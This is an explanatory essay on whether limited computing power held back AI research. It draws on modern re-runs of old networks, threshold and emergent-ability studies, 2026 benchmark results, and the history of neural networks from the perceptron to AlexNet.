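In *ATTN/11*, the programmer dbrll describes writing a program in 2026 to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer. The network has one layer and 1,216 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its task is to reverse a string of eight digits.

An ordinary program can reverse digits in a few instructions, but the network has to learn how from examples. For each position in the answer, it must learn which input position to copy from, whatever digits are there. A transformer does this with self-attention, which scores each position against every other, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to combine information from the positions. Training gradually moves almost all the weight to the correct position.

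The first version, written in Fortran, would have taken about 6.5 hours to train. Choosing a separate learning rate (the size of the adjustment after each example) for each part of the network cut this to an estimated 2.5 hours. Then dbrll rewrote the program in the machine's assembly language, used whole-number arithmetic, and replaced slow calculations such as exponentials with tables of stored answers. The final version learned the task in 350 steps, which took 5.5 minutes, and reversed all ten test strings correctly. It used 19.2 of the computer's 32 kilobytes of memory.

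Better programming made training about 70 times faster on the same computer. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* reports that an IBM machine from the 1960s also trained the transformer, but dbrll only estimates that the first version might take a week on that machine.

The experiment shows that 1970s computers were fast enough to train a transformer, but it is much weaker evidence that they could have trained a useful one. A 1970s researcher would also have lacked dbrll's advantages, which included knowing that the design works, testing the arithmetic on a modern computer first, and getting help from AI tools.

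### The 1989 digit reader with modern methods

A network that reads handwriting is a more practical test. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one on 7,291 small images of handwritten postcode digits. It had 9,760 parameters, and training took three days on a Sun workstation. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it and then added newer methods one at a time. The original images seem to have disappeared, so Karpathy used similar ones from a newer collection.

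| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| Original network, 1989 | 102 |
| Karpathy's reconstruction | 82 |
| with a different measure of error during training | 87 |
| and a newer way of adjusting the parameters | 72 |
| and training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| and some signals randomly switched off during training, with simpler artificial neurons | 32 |

The changes removed about 60% of the reconstruction's mistakes. The last two changes needed more passes through the images, so training on the 1989 workstation would have taken almost twelve days instead of three. Researchers could have waited that long, and the finished network would have read each digit about as quickly as before.

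Training the reconstruction on about seven times as many images also reduced its mistakes, to 54, and adding the modern methods reduced them to 24. The network's designers could therefore have done considerably better with their own hardware. But Karpathy then began to run out of easy improvements, and he concluded that further large gains in 1989 would have required a bigger computer.

### What a Cray of 1984 could have trained

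AI laboratories rarely had supercomputers, but a rough calculation shows what one might have achieved with today's methods. A four-processor Cray X-MP, a supercomputer of 1984, running at a billion operations a second for six months would have performed about 1.6 × 10^16 operations.

Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each word piece (a short word or part of a longer one) in the training text. Predicting the next piece takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The Cray could therefore have trained a model with 8 million parameters on 330 million word pieces:

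6 × 8 million × 330 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^16.

A billion operations a second is generous. The San Diego Supercomputer Center's X-MP had a peak speed of 840 million, according to SDSC (1985). NCAR's *CRI Cray X-MP*, a page from the American atmospheric research centre, gives a peak of 941 million for its machine but an average of only 225 million in use. At that average speed, the training would have taken more than two years. Neural networks mostly multiply tables of numbers, which suited the Cray well, so the training would probably have taken between six months and two years.

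The X-MP's main memory held about eight million numbers, so the parameters would have filled it and left no room for the calculations that correct them. NCAR bought an additional solid-state store with sixteen times the capacity for $3.5 million. With that store and its disks, the machine cost $20.1 million, and the centre used it for four years. A six-month run would have taken an eighth of that time and so cost about $2.5 million, before electricity and staff. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme budgeted $22.9 million for AI in 1987, so it could have paid for such a run if anyone had known what to train.

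Eldan and Li (2023) provide some evidence in *TinyStories* of what a model this small can do. They trained small language models on simple stories that used only words a three- or four-year-old would understand. Models with roughly 8 million parameters wrote several paragraphs of mostly correct English. GPT-4, a much larger model, graded their writing at about 7.7 out of 10 for grammar and 8.0 for consistency with the start of the story. The small models still made odd mistakes. In one test, a girl was stuck because the ladder she had climbed had fallen, and the model had a park ranger help her reach the top of the ladder.

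A research team in 1984 would probably have got worse results. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the training stories, and no comparable collection existed in 1984. GPT-2 small, an older model trained on ordinary text, scored only 5.4 for grammar and 4.3 for consistency in the same test, despite having 125 million parameters. Eldan and Li also trained their models for up to 30 hours on a modern graphics processor, which may have performed many times more operations than the Cray could in six months.

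The Cray would have been far too slow to train a modern chatbot. *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (MIT FutureTech, 2026) estimates that training a current frontier model takes about 10^26 operations. At a billion operations a second, that would take about three billion years.

### Running a method and finding it

All these experiments use a method that somebody had already found. Finding a method can take far more computing than using it once, because researchers also have to run the versions that fail.

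A 486 could perhaps have run Stockfish at Kasparov's level, but it was too slow for the testing needed to develop the program. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games. A thousand one-minute games take less than 17 hours on a 2020 desktop computer. On a 1995 Pentium, which examined positions about 1,250 times more slowly, they would take more than two years. Programmers at the time could have used shallower searches or fewer games, but this would have made it much harder to detect the small improvements that add up to a strong program.

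The difference is just as large for the digit reader. Karpathy's laptop trained the reconstruction in about 90 seconds, so twenty experiments would take half an hour. In 1989 they would have taken two months, even without the longer training the best version needed. On the Cray, each attempt at a language model would have taken six months, so twenty would have taken ten years.

Programs that learn can also do their most computationally demanding work, training, on other computers. According to hippke, Leela Chess Zero, which chooses moves with a neural network, can play at a rating of about 3000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium. But its developers trained the network on modern hardware, and nobody in the 1990s could have bought the trained parameters.

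In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec used evolution as an extreme case of trial and error, estimating that natural intelligence had taken at most about 10^18 survival experiments, including failures. Engineers should need far fewer, because they can often reject a bad idea by thinking about it. A mathematical argument, such as the one showing that alpha-beta pruning never changes a chess program's choice, needs no experiments. The amount of computing needed for a discovery therefore depends on the method, and nobody has measured how much AI researchers used on failed attempts.

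MIT FutureTech argues that more computing power would have brought the missing methods sooner. By 1957, Claude Shannon had described how to predict English text from the preceding words, and Frank Rosenblatt had invented the perceptron. With faster machines, researchers might have seen earlier which ideas were worth pursuing, and impressive results would have attracted more people and money. This is plausible, but running modern programs on old computers cannot confirm it, because such experiments show only what a known method can do.

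The history of back-propagation suggests that computing power was not the only obstacle. Researchers discovered early versions of this training method several times before it became common in the mid-1980s. ATTN/11 uses back-propagation, so a researcher with a PDP-11 could have demonstrated the method on a small problem in the 1970s. But funders who saw a network reverse eight digits would have had little reason to expect useful results from a much larger one.

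## Threshold models and experiments on sudden gains

A network that reverses eight digits looks like a toy, and even one ten times larger might have. A threshold model, such as Moravec's comparison with flight, predicts this.

The threshold may lie in the capability itself, if a program below a certain size cannot do the task at all. Only this kind of threshold supports the claim that computers had to reach a certain power before AI could work. The threshold may instead come from the scoring, if a test gives no credit for an answer that is almost right. In that case, programs were improving all along and people measured them badly. Or it may lie in usefulness, since a product is worth buying only when it beats the alternative. This could explain why customers stayed away from programs that were getting steadily better.

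### A task with fifty steps

Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A program starts by making a mistake in 10% of steps, and each tenfold increase in compute halves that rate. These numbers are invented. If *e* is the chance of error per step, the program completes the whole task with probability

(1 − *e*)^50.

| Compute | Errors per step | Tasks completed | Length of task it completes half the time |
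|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 10 | 5% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 100 | 2.5% | 28% | 27 steps |
| 1,000 | 1.25% | 53% | 55 steps |
| 10,000 | 0.625% | 73% | 111 steps |

The program gets 90% of steps right at first, and that share rises slowly towards 100%. It initially completes the whole task in only about one of 200 attempts, but after a thousandfold increase in compute it succeeds in more than half.

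The model assumes that the program never corrects its own mistakes. Adding a check that repairs half of these mistakes moves the program down one row, the same gain as running it on a computer ten times faster.

This is still a gentle threshold, because going from 8% to 53% takes a hundredfold increase in compute. How sudden the rise looks depends on how fast compute grows. The table below uses Nordhaus's price trends, the 20-month doubling that Sevilla and colleagues found for learning programs before 2010, and a recent growth rate of 4.1-fold a year cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

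| Growth in compute | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold gain | Time to go from 8% to 53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as prices fell in 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | 10.6 years | 21 years |
| Learning programs before 2010 | 20 months | 5.5 years | 11 years |
| As fast as prices fell in 1985–1995 | 11 months | 3 years | 6 years |
| Notable AI models in recent years | 6 months | 20 months | 3.3 years |

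A funder who reviews the program every three years would see its success rate rise from 8% to 17% between reviews if compute doubled every 20 months, and from 8% to 49% if it doubled every six months. At the pace before 2010, the program would work only part of the time for more than a decade, and funders could foresee its success. A program confined to 1-MIPS computers would stay in the same row of the table unless its owner let it run longer. An abrupt end to an AI winter therefore requires much faster growth in compute, a steeper fall in errors than the model assumes, or a new method.

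### When a product becomes worth buying

Dictation shows how a product can suddenly become useful without a jump in its performance. Suppose someone types 40 words a minute, so 100 words take 150 seconds. Dictating them takes 40 seconds, and correcting each mistake takes ten. Dictation then saves time only if the program makes fewer than 11 mistakes per 100 words. Typing is still faster after the error rate falls from 30% to 15%, but a further, smaller cut to 10% makes the program worth using.

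Nothing special happens to the error rate itself at 11%. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the general point that even a continuous score can contain a practically significant jump where performance passes a relevant baseline.

The threshold at which a program becomes useful depends on the buyer. If a computer can check the answers with little computation, an 8% success rate may be enough, since a program that tries repeatedly will succeed after about 13 attempts on average. But a self-driving car that stays on the road in 98% of journeys is unusable. Cheaper hardware can also make an unchanged program worth buying.

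These differences make a usefulness threshold a poor explanation for a downturn across the whole field. Different products should become worth buying in different years, so total sales should rise fairly gradually. A threshold is a better explanation for a single programme such as ARPA's speech research, where the armed forces were the main prospective customer.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of score

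Large language models revived the argument about whether capabilities themselves have thresholds. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives their definition as abilities at which a model performs no better than chance until it reaches a certain scale, and then does much better. Their examples included multi-step reasoning and translating after seeing only a few demonstrations.

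Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the choice of score. Researchers had often used exact-match accuracy, which counts an answer as wrong unless every part is right. When the three replotted results with continuous scores, such as ones based on the probability a model gives to the right answer, many of the jumps became smooth curves. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they conceded that some genuine jumps could exist.

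The 50-step model contains both kinds of curve, since errors per step fall steadily while completed tasks seem to take off. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives a formula for the delay. If an answer has *k* parts and the error in each falls as scale to the power −*α*, then demanding that all the parts be right multiplies the scale at which progress becomes visible by

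*k*^(1/*α*).

In the 50-step model, *α* is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, so the formula gives a factor of about 440,000. A test that counts only perfect answers as correct can therefore hide progress through many years of hardware improvement.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that mixing easy and hard questions can also hide progress. Suppose a larger model improves from 60% to 70% on the easy half of a test but drops from 30% to 20% on the hard half, perhaps because it has learned a shortcut that fails there. The average stays at 45%. If the next model improves on both halves, the average suddenly starts to rise.

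Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism weakens the evidence for thresholds in capability but not for thresholds in usefulness, because a customer who needs all 50 steps done has good reason to ignore the smoother score.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Later experiments found jumps that persist when the scoring method changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers also see sharp transitions in continuous scores and inside models during training.

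Luck in training accounts for some of the remaining jumps, as Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At each size they trained many copies that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of its training examples. At many sizes the copies fell into two groups, only one of which could handle the longer sums.

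The share of networks in the successful group rose gradually with network size. But researchers usually train only one network of each size, so they see a leap when one network falls in the unsuccessful group and the next larger one falls in the successful group, even though the chance of success has barely changed.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of the largest error on any digit, and the two groups remained. One-layer networks never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, and highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. The typical run succeeded only at a larger size, so anyone who trained one network per size would have overestimated the minimum size needed.

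The same pattern appeared in a language model with half a billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues randomly reset part of it 80 times and retrained each version on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored near zero because they did not answer in the required form. At 10% the versions split into two groups, and above 20% all 80 scored about as well as random guessing or better. A model three times as large reached that level consistently when questions made up 10% of the mixture.

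These results refine Moravec's argument that progress takes many attempts. If one run in five succeeds at a given size, a laboratory that can afford a single run has an 80% chance of missing the capability, while one that can afford ten has an 89% chance of finding it. Cheaper computers of the same speed could therefore have helped researchers working just above the minimum size, but extra attempts below that size would have achieved nothing.

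Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when a capability appears. They used language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each. In one test, a model had to continue a repeated sequence of digits. Some runs at smaller sizes never learned this, but all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. The probability a model assigned to the right digit stayed very small for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved versions, which were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

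The jump coincided with a change in the model's self-attention. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns from 16 components of the later version into the version saved just before the jump. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could. This is stronger evidence for a real threshold than the shape of a curve, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the capability appeared.

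Their next experiment suggests that better methods can lower such a threshold. A small transformer had to work out 16 binary digits, each depending on three digits of the input. Without help, it learned in jumps separated by long plateaus. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right digits, it learned smoothly and almost at once. The hint replaced a great deal of additional training, as McCarthy would have expected, but someone had to know the right digits to give it.

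All these experiments concern networks that learn from examples. They give little reason to think that the expert systems of the 1980s were close to a similar threshold, since people wrote their rules by hand.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

A method may also have a threshold if its advantage over older methods grows with the size of the computer. Researchers measure this advantage by how much less compute the new method needs to match the old one's performance. One earlier study estimated that better methods for training language models reduced the compute needed 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

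Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of that saving by removing improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Even after adding published estimates for the improvements they did not test, they could explain less than a hundredfold saving at small scale.

They then compared transformers of up to 29 million parameters with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in order and carries information forward. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the large training runs of 2023, they estimated a 352-fold reduction in compute. The transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text together accounted for 88% of the total reduction they could explain, measured on a logarithmic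 scale.

At 10^16 operations, however, a decade of better methods might reduce the computation needed only twentyfold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years. A Cray supercomputer of 1984 could have performed about 10^16 operations in six months, while a 1-MIPS computer would have needed more than 300 years.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limited compute can stop researchers from recognising a good method as well as from using it. This supports Moravec's complaint about ideas he could not test, and it makes poor results on a PDP-10 weaker evidence that an idea was bad. They also say some methods could do worse than their rivals on small computers and better on large ones, although they give no example.

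The 352-fold figure overstates how well the transformer's history supports this argument. Even at small scale the saving was eightfold, which a careful researcher could notice. The 352-fold figure also comes from extending a trend far beyond the networks that were trained, and it depends on how well the LSTMs were tuned.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this dependence on scale. If *A* is the quality of the available methods and *T* is training compute, capability is

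*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*.

Suppose *A* and *T* both start at 1,000, so capability is a million. Raising *A* to a million changes nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better methods. If compute then rises tenfold, capability rises a hundredfold, compared with tenfold under the old methods. A stock of unused ideas can therefore cause a sudden gain in capability when hardware improves.

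The same paper offers another explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' result. Researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they were using large computers. If so, researchers with small machines might have found other methods that suited small machines, and the measured advantage of scale would overstate how much slow hardware held them back.

### Two measures of progress in 2026

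Two tests of recent AI models show how much apparent progress depends on the choice of measure. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. Members of the public can solve every game, but the best models scored below 1% in March 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the standard setup |
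|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

The July score comes from The Decoder, the September score from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November score from ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

Part of this jump comes from the scoring. A model's score on each level is the square of its efficiency, so one that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many, the most the test allows, gets 4%. Later levels also count for more, with the fifth worth five times as much as the first.

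The technical setup made a large difference too. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and summarise older material. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With settings similar to those that helped Sol, it scored 99.9% in one case and at least 96.7% in every other. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when researchers gave it specially designed aids, but the same aids didn't help it on another game.

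The scores also rose faster than the 50-step model can explain by compute alone. In the model, going from 0.5% to 73% takes 10,000 times as much compute, so compute would have had to double every 18 days for eight months. Better methods, the setup and the scoring must have contributed, unless errors fall far more steeply with compute than the model assumes.

Still, ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" in capability, based on more than its total score. Once a leading model had worked out the rules of a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, whereas the foundation had expected models to solve games clumsily at first. With the more favourable setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of levels. This suggests a threshold within each game, when the model discovers the rules.

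An earlier test in the same series, ARC-AGI-1, shows that more compute may not be enough to cross such a threshold. From 2019 to 2024, developers greatly increased the compute and text used to train language models, but the models still did poorly on the test. Scores rose when developers built models that reason at length before answering. Reasoning also uses extra compute, but as of March 2026 the latest models that don't reason this way still performed poorly.

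METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no upper limit, called the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. By then, public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

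This growth is smooth on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster around 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but this was a change in the growth rate rather than a sudden jump. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with different treatments of the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

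The two records can be reconciled, because steady exponential growth in task length can look like a breakthrough on a test of fixed difficulty. Suppose a program is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. If its time horizon is *H*, it completes a task of length *L* with probability 0.5^(*L*/*H*). As the horizon grows from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16, its success rate on an eight-hour task rises from 0.4% to 6%, 25%, 50% and 71%. At METR's rate of growth, that takes about 14 months.

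Real tasks are more varied than this. For example, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many individual tasks may therefore have sharp thresholds that don't show up in a smooth average.

Neither record measures usefulness. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, roughly 18 times what a tester earned for completing one. If the cost halved every year, the model would become cheaper than a person at this task in a little over four years, even if it played no better.

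### Testing a threshold before reaching it

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that, before treating a jump as real, researchers use a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the wording, and remove worked examples from the prompt. They should also look for measurements inside the model that change before the visible jump. Given the work by Zhao and colleagues, they also need to train many copies of the model at each size. A jump that survives all these checks is probably real, but an experiment that produces the capability by changing its suspected cause is stronger evidence.

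Whether a threshold model can be refuted before computers reach the threshold depends on what it predicts for slower machines. If it predicts only that nothing will work until computers are fast enough, failures on slower machines are not evidence against it.

The 50-step model is easier to test because researchers can count errors in individual steps. Twenty attempts contain 1,000 steps, which should include about 100 errors at the starting level of compute and about 50 after a tenfold increase. If the second count were still near 100, researchers would know the model was wrong while nearly every attempt was still failing. Counting completed tasks would take many more attempts. At a success rate of 0.5%, researchers would need about 580 for a 95% chance of seeing even one success. They could also run the step test on a slow computer by giving the program ten times as long, provided it fitted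 in memory.

A program that succeeds below a stated threshold also refutes it. Carnegie Mellon's car, controlled by a notebook computer, followed roads with less computing power than DARPA had estimated its own vehicle would need. This refuted the estimate for following roads, but not for crossing open country.

Failure below a threshold is hard to interpret, because the method may be hopeless or the computer may be too small. The best way to find out is to run the same program with different amounts of compute and measure how quickly its errors fall. Chess programmers could compare faster and slower machines, but AI laboratories with 1-MIPS computers had few ways to vary compute other than letting programs run longer.

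## The neural-network breakthrough of 2012 as a test

In October 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest with about a third fewer mistakes than any rival. Its designers ran a method from the 1980s on much faster hardware. Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded* gives the usual explanation: "Raw computing power has caught up with decades-old algorithms." If that is right, neural networks must have failed earlier because computers were too slow, not because researchers lacked a method. That is plausible for the 1990s but not for the 1960s, when researchers did not yet have the method AlexNet used.

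### Why the first neural networks failed

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The training rule lowers the weights of the active inputs when the perceptron fires but should not, and raises them when it fails to fire but should. Rosenblatt proved that this procedure would find a correct set of weights in a finite number of steps if one existed.

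For some simple tasks, no choice of weights and threshold works. Suppose a unit with two inputs should fire when exactly one of them is on. Its threshold *θ* must be above zero, or it would fire with both inputs off. Each weight must be at least *θ*, so that either input alone can make it fire. But the two weights then add up to at least 2*θ*, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on.

A second layer of adjustable weights removes this limit, but more computing power alone does not. Nobody in the 1960s had a good rule for training a second layer, and Rosenblatt listed the lack of such a rule among the field's unsolved problems in 1962.

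Rosenblatt also complained about hardware. His Mark 1 machine filled a room and used electric motors to adjust its 512 weights. Two other groups built better hardware, according to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which drew on interviews with many of the people involved. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University made weights about a centimetre long from electroplated resistors, and Charles Rosen's group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute used magnetic cores. Both groups solved much of the hardware problem but still could not train a second layer. Widrow said they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By the mid-1960s, Widrow's group had moved on to filters for antennas, and Rosen's was turning to robots.

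Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, blamed the period's technology and said "the means of implementation were not there". But he also thought building a large machine would have been pointless, and was not sure what Rosenblatt would have done with more money.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved several limits of single-layer networks and guessed that adding layers would not help much. Many people took the book as a verdict on all neural networks. But Widrow's and Rosen's groups had already given up when it came out, and Marvin Denicoff, another official at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before then.

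Neural networks therefore began to decline while the rest of AI was still booming. The lack of a training rule explains this better than hardware does, since three groups with three kinds of hardware ran into the same problem. Other AI researchers did have much better access to digital computers, and simulating a network on a machine that did one thing at a time seemed a poor use of it.

### Back-propagation and the boom of the late 1980s

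Back-propagation supplied the missing rule. It starts with the error in a network's output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Paul Werbos had developed a similar method in the 1970s, but other researchers resisted applying it to neural networks. Back-propagation became popular only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their version in 1986.

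In one of their tests, a small network had to decide whether the number of active inputs was odd or even. It needed 45,200 training steps to learn this for four inputs. Minsky and Papert doubted this was a good result. Minsky told Olazaran that efficient learning had meant a few thousand trials in the 1960s, but that a million was now "not so bad". Cheaper computing had apparently made researchers more willing to accept slow learning.

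But the test itself did not need a computer of the 1980s. The network had 25 adjustable numbers, counting thresholds. At about six operations for each number in each step, training took

25 × 6 × 45,200 ≈ 6.8 million operations.

A 1-MIPS computer could do that in seven seconds, or just over a minute if each operation took ten instructions. Like the transformer on a PDP-11, the test could have run in the 1970s, and it would have shown that two layers of weights can learn what a perceptron cannot.

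Larger demonstrations were also possible at 1 MIPS. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English, trained for about 12 hours on a VAX. It reached 95% accuracy on its training words and 78% on new text from the same speaker.

Neural networks boomed just as the second AI winter began. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT estimated from publications that the number of people working in the field grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. A DARPA study proposed spending $390 million over eight years, and the agency approved $33 million for 28 months while cutting other AI research. Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official, described the programme as a gamble. Its supporters believed that large networks would do well on large problems even though small ones had done little, but he said the theory was "not good enough to support that statement".

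Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* looks back on a 1989 article in which Naomi Freundlich credited the revival to cheap memory, faster computers and better learning rules. Memory and computers had been improving for decades, while the better learning rules were recent. The revival is also hard to reconcile with any single hardware threshold for AI as a whole, because neural networks were rising while expert systems declined, even though researchers in both fields could buy the same computers.

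By the mid-1990s, banks were using Yann LeCun's neural networks to read cheques, and at one point the networks read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States. But they failed on larger and more complicated pictures, and many researchers switched to other methods, especially support vector machines, which learn a boundary between categories and have a tidier mathematical theory. Unlike the networks of the 1960s, these had a workable training rule, so a shortage of computing power explains their decline much better than it explains the earlier one.

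### Why graphics processors suited neural networks

An ordinary processor works through its instructions mostly one after another. A graphics processor, or GPU, contains hundreds of simple units that work at the same time, because a video game has to draw many parts of the screen at once. The work of training a neural network can be split up in a similar way. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds the results, and no neuron depends on the others in its layer, so hundreds of units can share the work. They can also share the calculations in back-propagation.

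Buying more ordinary computers helped far less. The usual training method at the time updated the weights after every example, so a group of computers would have had to exchange weights constantly, and the delays would have cancelled much of the gain. Moravec had run into a similar problem when he tried to run his robot-mapping program on the Connection Machine. A GPU put many processors on one chip, so a cheap graphics card could give a single program far more computing power.

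Until 2007, programmers who wanted to use a GPU for anything other than graphics had to disguise their calculations as graphics. The manufacturer Nvidia then released CUDA, which let them write ordinary programs for its chips. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used CUDA to test whether large, plain networks really failed or just needed more training time. Their GTX 280 graphics card ran the networks and back-propagation 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. At the pre-2010 growth rate of training compute, a 40-fold gain would have taken about nine years.

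They trained five networks to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The last column of the table shows the networks' training times multiplied by 40, an estimate of how long an ordinary processor would have taken.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test images misread | Time on the GPU | Estimated time without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
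| 2 | 1.3 million | 0.49% | 23 hours | 39 days |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 0.46% | 44 hours | 74 days |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 0.41% | 67 hours | 111 days |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 0.35% | 115 hours | 191 days |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 0.44% | 108 hours | 180 days |

Training all five took about 15 days with the GPU and would have taken more than a year and a half without it. Moravec described the same problem of slow trials in 1976, when it kept him from testing promising ideas.

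However, apart from the nine-layer network, errors fell gradually as the networks gained weights, so the results do not look like a threshold. The best network beat the previous record of 0.39%, set by a more complicated method, by only four images in 10,000. Some of the larger networks reached an error rate below 1% in less than two hours, which an ordinary processor could have matched in about three days.

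Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. Their experiment only partly supports this, because they also stretched, rotated and distorted the training images before every pass. The networks rarely saw exactly the same image twice, which kept them from memorising the examples. The experiment did not separate the effect of this variety from the effect of network size.

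### AlexNet and the ImageNet contest

Neural networks in the 1990s failed on photographs of ordinary things. A photograph can show a dog from any side, in any light, or partly behind a sofa, so a program needs many examples to learn what dogs have in common. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began collecting such examples in 2007. Her ImageNet collection eventually held 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories.

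Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that the project came close to failing. Li's group calculated that students would need more than 18 years to select and label the photographs, so it instead hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and finished in about two years.

In 2010 Li started a yearly contest with 1.4 million of the images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each image, and it made a mistake only if all five were wrong.

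| Year | Winning method | Images mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | support vector machine | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a neural network | 16.4% |

Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a convolutional network of the kind LeCun had developed about twenty years earlier. Such a network detects a small pattern, such as an edge, by applying the same few weights at every position in the image. Later layers combine these patterns into larger ones. Because every position shares the same weights, a network that learns to recognise an ear in one corner can recognise it anywhere.

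AlexNet differed from LeCun's networks mainly in size. LeCun's 1998 network had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, whereas AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. The Toronto group trained it on two GTX 580 video-game graphics cards, each with 512 processing units. Understanding AI estimates that this made training hundreds of times faster than on an ordinary processor. Cireşan and colleagues measured a much smaller speedup, 40-fold, although AlexNet used two newer cards.

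### How large a jump AlexNet was

If AlexNet crossed a threshold, its result should stand out from the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures how many years early the result came. The best error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. At the earlier pace, the second fall would have taken 9.4 ÷ 2.4 = 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years early. The estimate rises to four years if progress is measured by the logarithm of the error rate, and to six if it is measured by one divided by the error rate. All three estimates are below the ten years AI Impacts requires to call a jump substantial.

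This is weak evidence against a threshold, because the earlier trend rests on only two contests. If the 2010 winner had mislabelled 26.5% of the images instead of 28.2%, AlexNet would have been about 12 years early on the simplest measure. With the real figures, no program could have been ten years early on that measure, because even one that labelled every image correctly would have been only 9.8 years early.

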